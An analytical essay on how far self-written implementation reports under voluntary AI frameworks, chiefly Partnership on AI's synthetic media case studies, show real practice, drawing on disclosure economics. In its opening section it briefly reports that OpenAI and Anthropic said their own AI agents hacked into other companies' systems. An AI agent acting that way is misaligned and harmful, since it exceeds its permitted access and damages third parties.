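# What self-published implementation case studies under voluntary AI frameworks reveal about actual practice

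## What is an implementation case study, and who checks it?

A voluntary AI framework is a set of commitments or practices that a company or other organisation joins by choice, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Organisations that publicly join are called signatories. Signatories often publish an implementation case study, their own account of how they applied the framework in a particular product, decision or period. Outsiders rarely see inside these organisations, so these accounts are much of the public evidence on whether voluntary frameworks have any effect.

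The White House has brokered two well-known frameworks. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety commitments from seven AI companies. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wrote at the time that it was unclear how forceful such commitments would be without new legislation behind them. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and that left the companies to police themselves.

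Companies sign accords like this partly because of public pressure and partly in the hope of avoiding a law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit partnership of companies, media organisations, academics and civil society groups, runs a voluntary framework of its own, yet its staff conceded in *From Principles to Practices* (2024) that it is "often true" that technology companies promote voluntary governance to stave off regulation.

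The companies describe their own motives more favourably. Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, the press release for PAI's framework, includes a statement from each launch partner. The chief executives of Synthesia and D-ID, which both make AI video, said that the industry had to act together against misuse. Acting together also makes commercial sense, since a company that restricts its product alone is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. We can't tell from a company's motives what it did after it signed. It may have labelled its images even if it joined to keep legislators away, or never labelled them despite joining out of conviction.

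### Three forms of report

Companies usually report under AI frameworks through a narrative case study, an answered questionnaire or a periodic progress report. The company writes all three, or at least supplies all their content, but how much else it controls depends on the format.

The framework from Partnership on AI (PAI) is the main source of narrative case studies. It covers synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or altered, and contains recommendations for those who build the tools and those who create or distribute the content. PAI could not make anyone follow the recommendations, but it required each supporter to contribute a written case. PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* reports that all eighteen supporters had submitted one by the last round. The BBC, for example, wrote about using AI face-swapping to hide the identities of people it interviewed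 for a documentary on Alcoholics Anonymous.

The BBC chose that subject itself, as every supporter did. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), the blank template, has required and suggested questions under seven headings, from the organisation's background to its lessons learned, plus a space for anything else. Its instruction to companies on the framework's three principles (disclosure, consent and transparency) is "Choose only what is applicable." One supporter could write about its general policy and another about a single disputed piece of content. PAI then acted as something like an editor. By its own account, its staff "pushed emphatically for more detail", and they later described the process as iterative. PAI also published the finished case studies.

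Nobody in this arrangement checked the facts. The framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, states that "PAI will not be auditing or certifying organizations." An editor who presses for detail can make a case study much more useful, but the added detail still comes from the company. PAI hoped that civil society groups would use the published cases to hold companies to account, which leaves the checking to people with less access than PAI had.

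When a company fills in a questionnaire, it no longer chooses which subjects to cover. The best-known example grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023. That process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way of monitoring who was following it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting questionnaire, a set of structured questions on the code's eleven actions, in areas such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The questionnaire opened in February 2025. By 19 November 2026 the public table held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The organisations listed include OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea.

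The company writes the answers, and the OECD publishes them in full and unedited. In the notice beside the table, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publishing them. It makes the submitting organisation solely responsible for accuracy, and adds that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

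According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links open. The organisation must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may delist it if it gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its own report. But OECD staff do not examine the substance of the answers, so somebody else, such as a journalist, researcher or former employee, would usually have to discover a discrepancy first.

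A progress report covers a set period and is organized by the company's earlier promises. In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which contains eight commitments on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord's *Progress Update* collects the signatories' own statements, company by company, of what they had done between the signing and September 2024. Each signatory decided what to mention under the commitments, and the statements appeared on the accord's website.

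Sometimes another organisation compiles the entries, as Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, does for a set of commitments against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Portnoff explains in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Thorn and its partner recommended quarterly reports, but some companies agreed only to annual ones. So Civitai, which submitted its first report in July 2024, was due to report every three months, while Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI first appeared in Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025).

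The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the election updates together with companies' replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner. In December 2024 it asked all 27 signatories for further information, and twelve responded. It then rated each company on each commitment, and one of its ratings was "commitment met per self-report". That label honestly reflects the limits of the review, which made a useful comparison between what the companies said and what they had promised but did not check what they had done.

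The 2026 White House accord may introduce a stronger check. In early December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

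### Four things a company can claim

A company that says "We label AI images" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The table gives four versions of the sentence that might appear in a report by a hypothetical company that makes an image generator and has joined a framework that recommends labels.

| Type of claim | What the company is asserting | The invented sentence |
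|---|---|---|
| Policy claim | A rule, tool or process exists | "Our rules require a label on every image our generator makes." |
| Practice claim | The company in fact applied the rule, this often and to these things | "From January to June we put a label on 97% of the images our generator made." |
| Change claim | The company acted differently because of the framework | "We put a label on those images because we joined the framework, and would not have done so otherwise." |
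| Effect claim | The action reduced harm or reached its goal | "Because of the label, fewer people mistook our images for photographs." |

None of these guarantees the next. A company can have a rule and ignore it. It can label nearly everything but have already planned to do so, in which case the framework changed nothing. It can also start labelling because of the framework and find that viewers ignore the labels.

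An outsider can confirm the policy claim by reading the rules. Checking the practice claim takes more work. A researcher could generate a few hundred images and count how many are labeled, but this would only test the product as it stands that day. To test the effect claim, an experimenter could show the same images to a group of people, with labels for half of them and without labels for the rest, then compare how many in each half take the images for photographs.

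The claim that joining the framework changed what a company did is the hardest to check, because it depends on what the company would have done over the same months had it not joined. The company's managers can offer an opinion on that, and outsiders have to estimate it.

Comparing a company's practice before and after it joined a framework can be a badly misleading way to measure the framework's effect. Suppose the invented company labelled 60% of its images in the year before it joined and 97% in the year after, a rise of 37 percentage points. Suppose also that similar companies that never joined went from 58% to 93% over the same two years, a rise of 35 points. Then the framework accounts for perhaps 2 points of the company's rise, assuming the company would otherwise have improved as much as the others. The rest came from something that affected all the companies, such as customers' demands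 or a coming law. Such laws are a real possibility for AI labels. Partnership on AI noted that policymakers in China and Spain had announced plans to require them while its own case studies were still coming in.

Comparing companies that joined with companies that did not is also a problem, because those that joined may already have been doing the work. Some of PAI's launch partners indicated that they were. In the Partnership on AI press release, the head of the voice-cloning company Respeecher said the company had been committed to controlling the technology since its founding more than five years earlier. Adobe's statement was mostly about the Content Authenticity Initiative, a programme it launched in 2019 to attach records of origin to digital content.

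The same initiative appears again in 2024. Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord update, which was supposed to cover progress since February of that year, lists steps Adobe had taken "as part of our commitment" to the accord. The first is co-founding the Content Authenticity Initiative. The initiative may well have been useful in an election year, but Adobe co-founded it more than four years before anyone signed the accord, so the accord cannot have caused it. A reader who did not know the date would probably count it as a change resulting from the accord.

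Better questions would help a little. PAI's template includes a required question on whether the framework "improved any processes, procedures, or policies", and another on whether the organisation can measure how well its disclosure methods work. Companies can answer the first by claiming a change and the second by claiming an effect, but no question covers what the organisation was doing before it joined. A company can therefore report improvements without giving readers a baseline.

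### Two readings of the same report

Suppose the invented company publishes its 97% figure and the number is accurate. The company may have changed its behaviour, building a labelling system that it would not have built without joining the framework. Or the report may be an example of selective disclosure, which means publishing true but favourable facts while leaving out unfavourable ones. The figure might cover only the company's own app, and the report might not mention that the company also sells its generator to other businesses, whose images carry no label.

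The problem with that report is a line the company left out. Nothing in the report is false, so the company could in good conscience sign an attestation of accuracy like the one the OECD requires, and a fact-checker who went through the report line by line would not find the problem.

Both readings can be true at once. The company may have built the label for its app because of the framework, and may have kept quiet about its business customers because the situation there was embarrassing. It therefore makes little sense to sort whole reports into honest and dishonest ones. PAI's template leaves companies free to describe the hardest decision they faced that year or the easiest, depending on how frank they want to be. When Partnership on AI staff read their first collection, they found that some organisations had given specific examples of borderline content, while others "offered only broad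 acknowledgment" that creative freedom and safety can conflict.

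## How much can a favourable account written by the company itself prove?

A favourable report is evidence that a company kept its promise only if a company that broke the promise would have been less likely to publish the same report. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the report if the company kept its promise by the probability if it didn't. If the ratio is 1, the report shouldn't change anyone's mind.

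Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to keep or break its promise to label AI images. Suppose also that 90% of companies that keep such promises publish a favourable report, and that 70% of those that break them do too, since nearly every company can find something good to write about. (The figures in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) Out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 promise-keepers and 70 promise-breakers publish a favourable report. Promise-keepers therefore publish 90 of the 160 reports, so a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence that the company keeps its promise from 50% to about 56%.

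Suppose an outsider checks each report before it is published. Only 10% of the promise-breakers now publish a favourable report. The figure for promise-keepers also falls slightly, to 85%, because checkers make mistakes. Of the 95 favourable reports that remain, 85 come from promise-keepers, so a reader's belief that a company with a favourable report kept its promise should rise to about 89%. The likelihood ratio rises from about 1.3 to 8.5.

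It would take nine unchecked reports to match one checked report, even if the nine were independent. Reports from the same company aren't independent, because the same people decide what goes into all of them.

The 70% figure matters most here, and it is a guess. A defender of case studies could argue that it should be much lower because employees would notice a false account and company lawyers would stop it. At 30%, an unchecked report would raise belief to 75%, a useful increase. But this argument applies mainly to invented facts, since lawyers have little reason to stop selective disclosure.

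### When silence is bad news

In the unchecked example, silence is stronger evidence than a report. Ten of the 100 promise-keepers publish nothing favourable, compared with 30 of the 100 promise-breakers, so a reader who finds no favourable report should lower their estimate of the chance that the company keeps its promises from 50% to 25%. If readers reason this way, companies are under pressure to publish, and under some conditions they will disclose everything.

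Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses the true number, a result economists call unravelling. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

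Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, so his best strategy is to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom noted that buyers must be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of an AI company's case study can sometimes verify the facts it reports, but they have no way of verifying that it reports everything the company knows.

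Unravelling also fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One explanation it offers is that investors don't know whether a manager has the information, so a manager who stays silent about bad news may be assumed to have nothing to report.

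Readers' doubt about whether a company has measured its results can protect it when it publishes nothing. Suppose a company labels images, and some percentage of the labels survive when users share them. Suppose also that readers consider every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely and think there is an even chance that the company has measured it. A company that has measured will then publish any result above about 41% and withhold anything lower. Readers who understand this will treat silence like a result of about 41%, so a company with a true result of 10% benefits from saying nothing. If readers were 90% sure that the company had measured, the cut-off would fall to about 24%, and if they were certain, it would fall to zero.

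AI companies can easily benefit from this doubt. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study Template* (2024) asks whether an organisation can measure how well its disclosure methods work, but not what the measurements showed. A company that knows half its labels disappear could answer the question in full without reporting that figure.

Outside news sometimes reveals that a company has been withholding information. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), investors can tell that managers were withholding information if bad news arrives from elsewhere and the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. Similarly, if a researcher found that most of a company's images circulated without labels, and the company replied the next day with a year of its own measurements,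 everyone would learn that it had been measuring all year.

Real readers are also less suspicious than the ones in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback, and the senders who withheld had, on average, predicted this correctly. Readers of case studies get little such feedback, since they seldom find out what a company left out.

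### One case, chosen by the company

A framework can make case studies mandatory for its supporters, as Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* does by requiring one from each supporter every year. This rule is useful because the companies with the least to show would otherwise have been the most likely to submit nothing. But it also means that readers learn nothing from the fact that a company published a case study. Any evidence has to come from the contents, and the company still chooses the case and how much detail to give.

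A company can also stay silent by never joining a framework. Readers can't conclude much from that, since the company may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. He found an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by acting differently, in which the salesman always reports the most favourable observations and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Under a framework that requires one case a year, the limit is one observation.

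A single favourable case that a company chooses to publish about itself can be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose two companies each made ten hard decisions about synthetic media last year, and one handles such decisions well 90% of the time and the other 40%. The better company is almost certain to have at least one good decision to write up, and the worse company has a 99.4% chance. A reader who sees one well-handled case, and doesn't know which company wrote it, should think the two almost equally likely. If an outsider had picked the case at random, a good one would have been more than twice as likely to come from the better company.

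Companies may not always choose their most flattering case. Partnership on AI (PAI) encouraged supporters to write about grey areas, and some did. The dating app Bumble, for example, discussed a member who uploads a photo altered to show them somewhere they have never been. A company that wants to seem thoughtful might well prefer a case like that to an easy success. Even so, PAI's staff concluded that a voluntary exercise would probably not be enough to get companies to share such examples at scale.

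The template also gives companies some choice about which details to include. They must say whether applying the framework improved any of their processes, but the question of whether it made any of them more challenging is optional, as is the question of whether the case was a grey area. "Were any challenges not overcome?" is compulsory and hard to answer honestly without revealing a weakness, though a company could still choose a case in which it overcame every challenge.

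### Statements that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the seller can't lie. This is reasonable for facts that a buyer can later verify, but case studies also contain many statements that no outsider could show to be false. Grossman's example is a doctor. His medical school and the number of malpractice suits against him are easy to verify, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is not, because it isn't clear what "best" means. An AI company's claim to take a responsible approach has the same problem.

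*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into models where people can withhold information but not lie, and models where they can say anything. Economists call the second kind of communication cheap talk, because the words themselves carry no penalty for the speaker.

A claim that nobody can verify can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagined a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would prefer a demanding job with high ability and an easier one with low ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A company that wants the public to think well of its safety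 work, whatever that work is like, is in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability.

Between these extremes, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can convey information only in broad categories. Suppose a company's labelling deserves a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and the company wants readers to think it is 10 points better than it is. It doesn't want to seem perfect, perhaps because customers would then rely on labels that aren't there. The most it can credibly convey is whether its score is above or below 30. Readers who hear "low" will estimate 15 and those who hear "high" will estimate 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company with a true score of 20 would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to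 65, so it says "low". If the company wanted to look 25 or more points better than it is, its statements would convey nothing.

Vagueness isn't always a sign of bad faith. Readers who know that a company has a motive to exaggerate would discount a precise score anyway, so a rough statement may be all that the company can get them to believe. A company can communicate more precisely when its interests are closer to its readers' interests. TikTok, for example, wrote in its case study that its detection and labelling would benefit if the companies that build AI models added more watermarks or records of origin. TikTok has good reason to tell those companies accurately what it needs from them, so a reader can probably trust that request more than a company's description of its own diligence.

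### Statements that carry weight without a check

Some statements are credible because they would be expensive to make if they were false. In Grossman's second case, a product's quality is too costly to verify, but the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a breakdown. An image company could similarly offer to pay anyone who finds an unlabelled image from its generator, an offer it couldn't afford if it labelled only half its images.

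A dated figure gives a weaker form of the same protection against false claims. If a company writes that it labelled 97% of the images it made between January and June, a former employee, or a researcher who saved a few thousand of those images, could show that the figure was wrong. A company that labelled 60% therefore has a reason not to print 97%. The protection disappears if nobody outside the company has the data, as with a claim that staff reviewed 97% of complaints within a day.

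Admitted failures are credible because companies rarely confess to failures they didn't have. If 20% of companies with a certain failure admit to it, and 1% of companies without it report it by mistake, then an admission has a likelihood ratio of 20. A reader who started at even odds should then be about 95% sure that the failure happened. The admission is much weaker evidence that the company is honest in general.

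A company that explains in its case study why it reversed an earlier decision concedes that the first decision was wrong. Outsiders who saw the product before and after can also check that the change took place.

However, a company can also choose which problems to admit for effect. Meta's case study in PAI's November 2024 collection is a good example. Claire Leibowicz, PAI's head of AI and media integrity, described the problem in the Content Authenticity Initiative's interview *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* Meta had been labelling images "made with AI" and got a lot of backlash from creators who had made only minor edits. This is almost certainly true, and it is useful to other companies designing labels. But the creators already knew about the problem, so Meta revealed little by writing about it. Admitting to excessive labelling was also convenient for Meta, because critics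 of social media companies usually worry that they label too little.

A company risks even less by admitting to a problem that everybody shares. The PAI framework notes that making labels and other signals durable is still an open research challenge, so a company that reports difficulty with this looks no worse than its rivals. And if readers start to trust reports that contain an admission, companies that break their promises will add one too. The admission then becomes about as common in bad companies' reports as in good ones, and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Admissions remain useful evidence only when the company would have preferred not to make them, as when it reports a failure of its own that no outsider had noticed.

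### Can a report change the company that writes it?

The best reply to these doubts is that a report can serve purposes other than proof. Some scholars of corporate responsibility defend "aspirational talk", in which a company describes itself as better than it yet is. They argue that such talk can improve conduct even when it is inaccurate. An engineer who wants time to fix the labels can quote the published case study to her manager. Whoever gathers the facts for the case study may also discover that half the labels are missing.

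This is plausible, and the disclosure models don't rule it out, since they concern what readers should believe, not how writing a report affects the company. But it fits promises better than case studies, which mostly describe what a company has already done. Publishing could also reduce the pressure on a company to do the work, because it gets the credit on publication if readers are as trusting as many of those in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

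Testing the claim would require comparing companies that wrote case studies with similar companies that didn't, before and after the case studies were written. The evidence for PAI's programme is much weaker. Leibowicz said in the same interview that Meta, Google and OpenAI, among others, had referred to the framework in developing their policies and practices, and that newsrooms had used it to write their own AI principles. If she is right, the framework had some influence, but this doesn't show that writing a case study about it did. The evidence for the programme's influence is also partly self-reported, because she was describing the success of her own programme and, for the newsrooms, cited the case reports of the BBC and the CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster.

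The other half of the defence is stronger. A published account, even a false one, can give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Suppose a company reports that it labels 97% of its images, and a researcher finds labels on only 60% of the same images. The company then has to explain the contradiction, whereas without the published figure the researcher's result would only be disappointing. This works only if the account contains a claim precise enough to contradict and outsiders can test it. Companies know this, so one that expects to be tested but doubts it would pass has a good reason to write about its values and leave out the percentage.

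## What do the Partnership on AI case studies say companies did?

Partnership on AI (PAI) launched its synthetic media framework in February 2023, after a year of drafting with more than 50 organisations. The framework addresses three groups, which PAI calls builders, creators and distributors. Distributors include platforms that only host other people's content. One organisation can belong to several groups, as when a social media platform offers its users an AI image tool.

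Many of the recommendations concern disclosure. Direct disclosure is a label or notice telling the audience that content was made or altered with AI. Indirect disclosure is a machine-readable signal of origin, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that the audience doesn't normally see. PAI asks builders to "make best efforts" to add indirect disclosure to what their tools produce. It asks creators to disclose synthetic elements, especially when people would see the content differently if they knew. It asks distributors to disclose other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it.

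It would be hard to show that anyone had broken recommendations worded like these. A company that tried a watermark and dropped it can say it made its best efforts, and a platform that labels almost nothing can say it was rarely confident. PAI asks readers to think of the document as a constitution rather than a set of laws, though it was stricter about the case studies.

### How the counts fit together

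In the first round, ten supporters submitted cases in March 2024 and Partnership on AI (2024) wrote one itself, on deepfakes in elections, so PAI has described the round as both ten cases and eleven. In November Partnership on AI (2024) released five more, from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic (which makes tools for authenticating images) and researchers at Stanford. Google and two non-profits, Meedan and Code for Africa, supplied a final round of three. In total, eighteen supporters supplied one case each, and PAI's own brings the number to nineteen. In June 2025 Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) based the recommendations in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* on the eighteen supporters' cases, which they called a "limited sample".

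Only thirteen of the eighteen supporters are companies or broadcasters writing about their own products and programmes. The other five are non-profits and academics, who mostly analysed content or risks that other people had created. Code for Africa, for instance, wrote about an AI-generated video of a burning South African flag that a political party distributed shortly before the 2024 election. Cases like this can be more critical than a company's account of itself. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt questioned how much the framework's main remedy could do about material that is harmful even if nobody shares it. But these cases don't show how a signatory applied the framework to itself.

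PAI originally asked for a case every year. By June 2025, more than two years after the launch supporters joined, the collection still held only one case from each. Google joined in July 2023, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media* (2023), and its only case appeared after November 2024. A second case from the same company on the same product would have let readers compare its practice over time without an auditor.

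### A detector still in development

Despite its title, Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024) is mostly about a tool that adds nothing to the images. OpenAI, which makes the image generator DALL·E, compared three ways of showing where an image came from. Metadata is easy to add and, at least in principle, anyone can read it, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI thought people could evade watermarks fairly easily too. It therefore chose to build a classifier, a model that judges whether DALL·E 3 made an image, because a classifier can still work after someone crops or screenshots the image. However, the public sees no disclosure, because OpenAI keeps the classifier and decides who can use it.

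In OpenAI's early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. OpenAI did not give separate rates for missed images and false alarms, which a platform would need to know. If a platform checked 10,000 images, 100 of them from DALL·E, with a classifier that was 99% accurate on both DALL·E and other images, it would catch 99 of the 100. But it would also flag 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its flags would be wrong.

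The classifier had not launched when OpenAI wrote the case, which The Logic's *Generative AI content is flooding the internet* took as a sign that the whole field was "still very much a work in progress". OpenAI committed to a date, the first half of 2024, and appears to have met it. In May 2024, *OpenAI doesn’t want people to use DALL-E for deepfakes* (Gülen, 2024) reported that OpenAI was introducing a detection tool that the company said could identify 98.8% of DALL·E 3 images.

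OpenAI's case study was also out of date, and it understated what the company was doing. OpenAI discussed metadata only as an option with serious weaknesses. But Partnership on AI noted in its analysis of the cases, published the same month, that DALL·E had that year begun to carry signals based on C2PA, an open technical standard for recording where content came from.

The most candid passage describes a classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, partly because teachers and others were asking for guidance. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July, citing its low accuracy and the worry that people would use it for consequential decisions despite its stated limitations. PAI's staff singled out this account as the kind of honest reflection they wanted from everyone. Anyone who had used the tool could see that it was gone, so OpenAI risked little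 by admitting this. The explanation is more valuable, because OpenAI concluded that users may ignore a tool's stated limitations and gave that as a reason to restrict access to its image classifier. OpenAI was less forthcoming about text watermarking. It wrote that it had hired a researcher to work on this in 2022 but didn't say what came of the work, which the press later reported on.

### Work that began before the framework

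Adobe made one of the collection's strongest claims about actual practice. In Partnership on AI's *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure* (2024), Adobe wrote that it automatically attaches a Content Credential to everything its Firefly image generator produces. The credential is a signed record, built on C2PA, that identifies the file as AI-generated and names the model used. Firefly users had generated nearly 6 billion assets since its launch in March 2023. Outsiders can at least check whether Adobe now attaches these credentials by generating some images and running them through its public inspection tool.

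The 6 billion figure measures how much people used Firefly and gives little indication of how many viewers saw a credential. Adobe conceded that a social media platform might strip the credential when someone uploads the image, but didn't estimate how often this happens. Independent tests would have to show whether labels work on the platforms. Adobe's claim to provide direct disclosure is also generous, because its example is a notification shown to a user downloading an image from Firefly, who already knows that AI made it. PAI's definition of direct disclosure refers to viewers and listeners, who would need to put the image into the inspection tool themselves or click an icon, if the publisher had added one.

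Adobe had been working on Content Credentials since 2019 and had attached them to its stock images since 2022. It listed this earlier work among its advantages in building Firefly. It also wrote that its leaders quickly decided to attach credentials to Firefly's output "in keeping with the PAI Framework and our own AI Ethics program". The framework was about a month old when Firefly launched, although Adobe may have seen drafts. Adobe would probably have done the same without the framework, though it may have made the decision easier to defend internally.

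Synthesia's case raises the same doubt. The company sells videos in which AI-generated avatars speak a customer's script. According to Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, the case was about obtaining consent from the people whose likenesses Synthesia uses and moderating content when it is created, before a video can reach a social network. Synthesia sorted content into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a grey zone. Its examples of difficult calls, including misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency, make its account more useful than a general statement about balancing safety and creativity.

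Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* dates both the company's consent rule and its decision to moderate at the point of creation to "day one", in 2017. In a later article, Synthesia described the Partnership on AI framework as the moment its work began to look less like one company's principles and more like shared industry practice. This benefit is plausible, because a customer or regulator may take a safeguard more seriously once other companies have endorsed it. But the claim is about how the work looked, and the work was already under way.

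Bumble wrote about photo verification, in which AI compares a member's profile pictures with a selfie the app asks them to take. Partnership on AI's *Love on the Mainframe* dates this process to 2016. Bumble said generative AI had created a new problem by making it harder to rely on photos as proof of identity. It wanted to catch fake profiles without punishing members who used AI creatively on genuine ones. It thought C2PA could solve its detection problems, but only if the whole industry supported it.

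OECD's *Bumble Deploys AI 'Deception Detector' to Reduce Fake Profiles and Scams* (2024) records that user reports of spam, scams and fake profiles fell by 45% within two months of Bumble launching a separate tool. This drop doesn't establish that the tool worked. There could have been fewer fake profiles, but the remaining ones could also have been more convincing, or something else could have changed during those two months. Nothing in the record connects the tool to PAI's framework.

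### Where a label should begin

The large platforms had the more practical problem of deciding how much AI use should trigger a label and what the label should say. TikTok asked creators to disclose content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited, and added a toggle for doing so when they posted. According to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, one difficulty for the company was deciding where to draw this line. The disclosure rule and the toggle are policy claims. To judge the practice, readers would need to know how many AI-generated posts creators declared, which PAI's account doesn't report.

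Meta's trouble with creators who had made only minor edits showed that it had set the threshold for its label in the wrong place, and it changed the label in response. Microsoft's case was about LinkedIn, which shows users information from an image's C2PA metadata. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* explains that the engineers had to choose which technical details would help users, and that subtle changes in wording could alter how users understood those details.

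In Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google supports prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, but says a plain "AI or not" label can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust. One reason is that people who see labels on some images may assume every unlabelled image is authentic. Google used its research to design disclosures for YouTube, Search and its advertising business.

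This group of cases is probably the most useful to other companies, because several competitors independently ran into the same problem and had little reason to invent it. Google's conclusion is convenient for Google, which would otherwise have to label a great deal of content prominently, so readers would want to see the research. PAI's summaries include the conclusion but not the numbers behind it.

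### The BBC said yes and CBC said no

Two public broadcasters considered using AI to disguise people who had agreed to speak anonymously, and reached opposite decisions.

The BBC programme *I'm An Alcoholic: Inside Recovery* relied on interviews with members of Alcoholics Anonymous, who by tradition do not reveal their identities outside meetings. In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC explained that blurring so many faces would have weakened the programme and might have made the interviewees look like criminals. The production team got everyone's consent before filming and then replaced their faces. A narrator explained the technique at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" appeared whenever an interviewee was on screen. The BBC reported that the face replacement added cost but disclosure did not, and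 that the team had to film all the key interviews on one day so that conditions would match.

Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024) describes a local news team that considered using AI to disguise a victim of online romance fraud. The man had lost tens of thousands of dollars and had not told his family. The producers found software that would turn his footage into a virtual person of similar age with a different voice, while preserving his tone and emotions. CBC's standards office refused because the software company had not made clear what it did with private data, and the generated face might resemble a real person. CBC was also generally reluctant to create fake identities, because even viewers who knew the face was artificial would form an impression of a personality from it. CBC later published a rule against using AI to generate a new voice or likeness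 for any confidential source.

Both decisions fit the framework. PAI lists "creating realistic fake personas" among the techniques that people can use either responsibly or to cause harm, so the BBC could use one if it had consent and told its viewers. CBC created no synthetic media, so it had nothing to disclose. The framework discourages a third option, replacing the faces without telling anyone. It thus offers some guidance on how a broadcaster should use the technology, but very little on whether to use it at all.

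The Framework is still a constraint, but it probably wasn't what stopped CBC or the BBC from misleading viewers. CBC wrote that its own standards were "more constraining than the Framework" and contained all the principles it had applied. The BBC's production team said its captions were in line with the BBC's editorial guidelines. A rule changes behaviour only when it is stricter than what an organisation would have done anyway, and the Framework seems to have been looser. It might matter more to a young company with no editorial code.

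The BBC can't have been following the published framework, because PAI launched it two months after the programme aired. The trade magazine Broadcast confirms the air date of 7 December 2022. The BBC nevertheless wrote of its "responsibility under the Framework" to disclose. It may have seen a draft, since PAI was consulting media organisations throughout 2022. Otherwise, the BBC was explaining its decision by citing a framework that didn't exist when it made the decision.

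The broadcasters disagreed mainly about whether viewers would understand the disclosure, and neither had evidence on it. CBC believed that public understanding of the technology was too poor, but acknowledged that it had no readily available data on whether audiences would be misled. The BBC felt that its disclosure was enough, but acknowledged that it had not assessed whether viewers understood it. A modest experiment with the finished programme could have given both of them some evidence. It might not have settled the disagreement, because CBC was unwilling to accept even a small chance of misleading people and also had doubts about its software supplier, a concern absent from the BBC's account.

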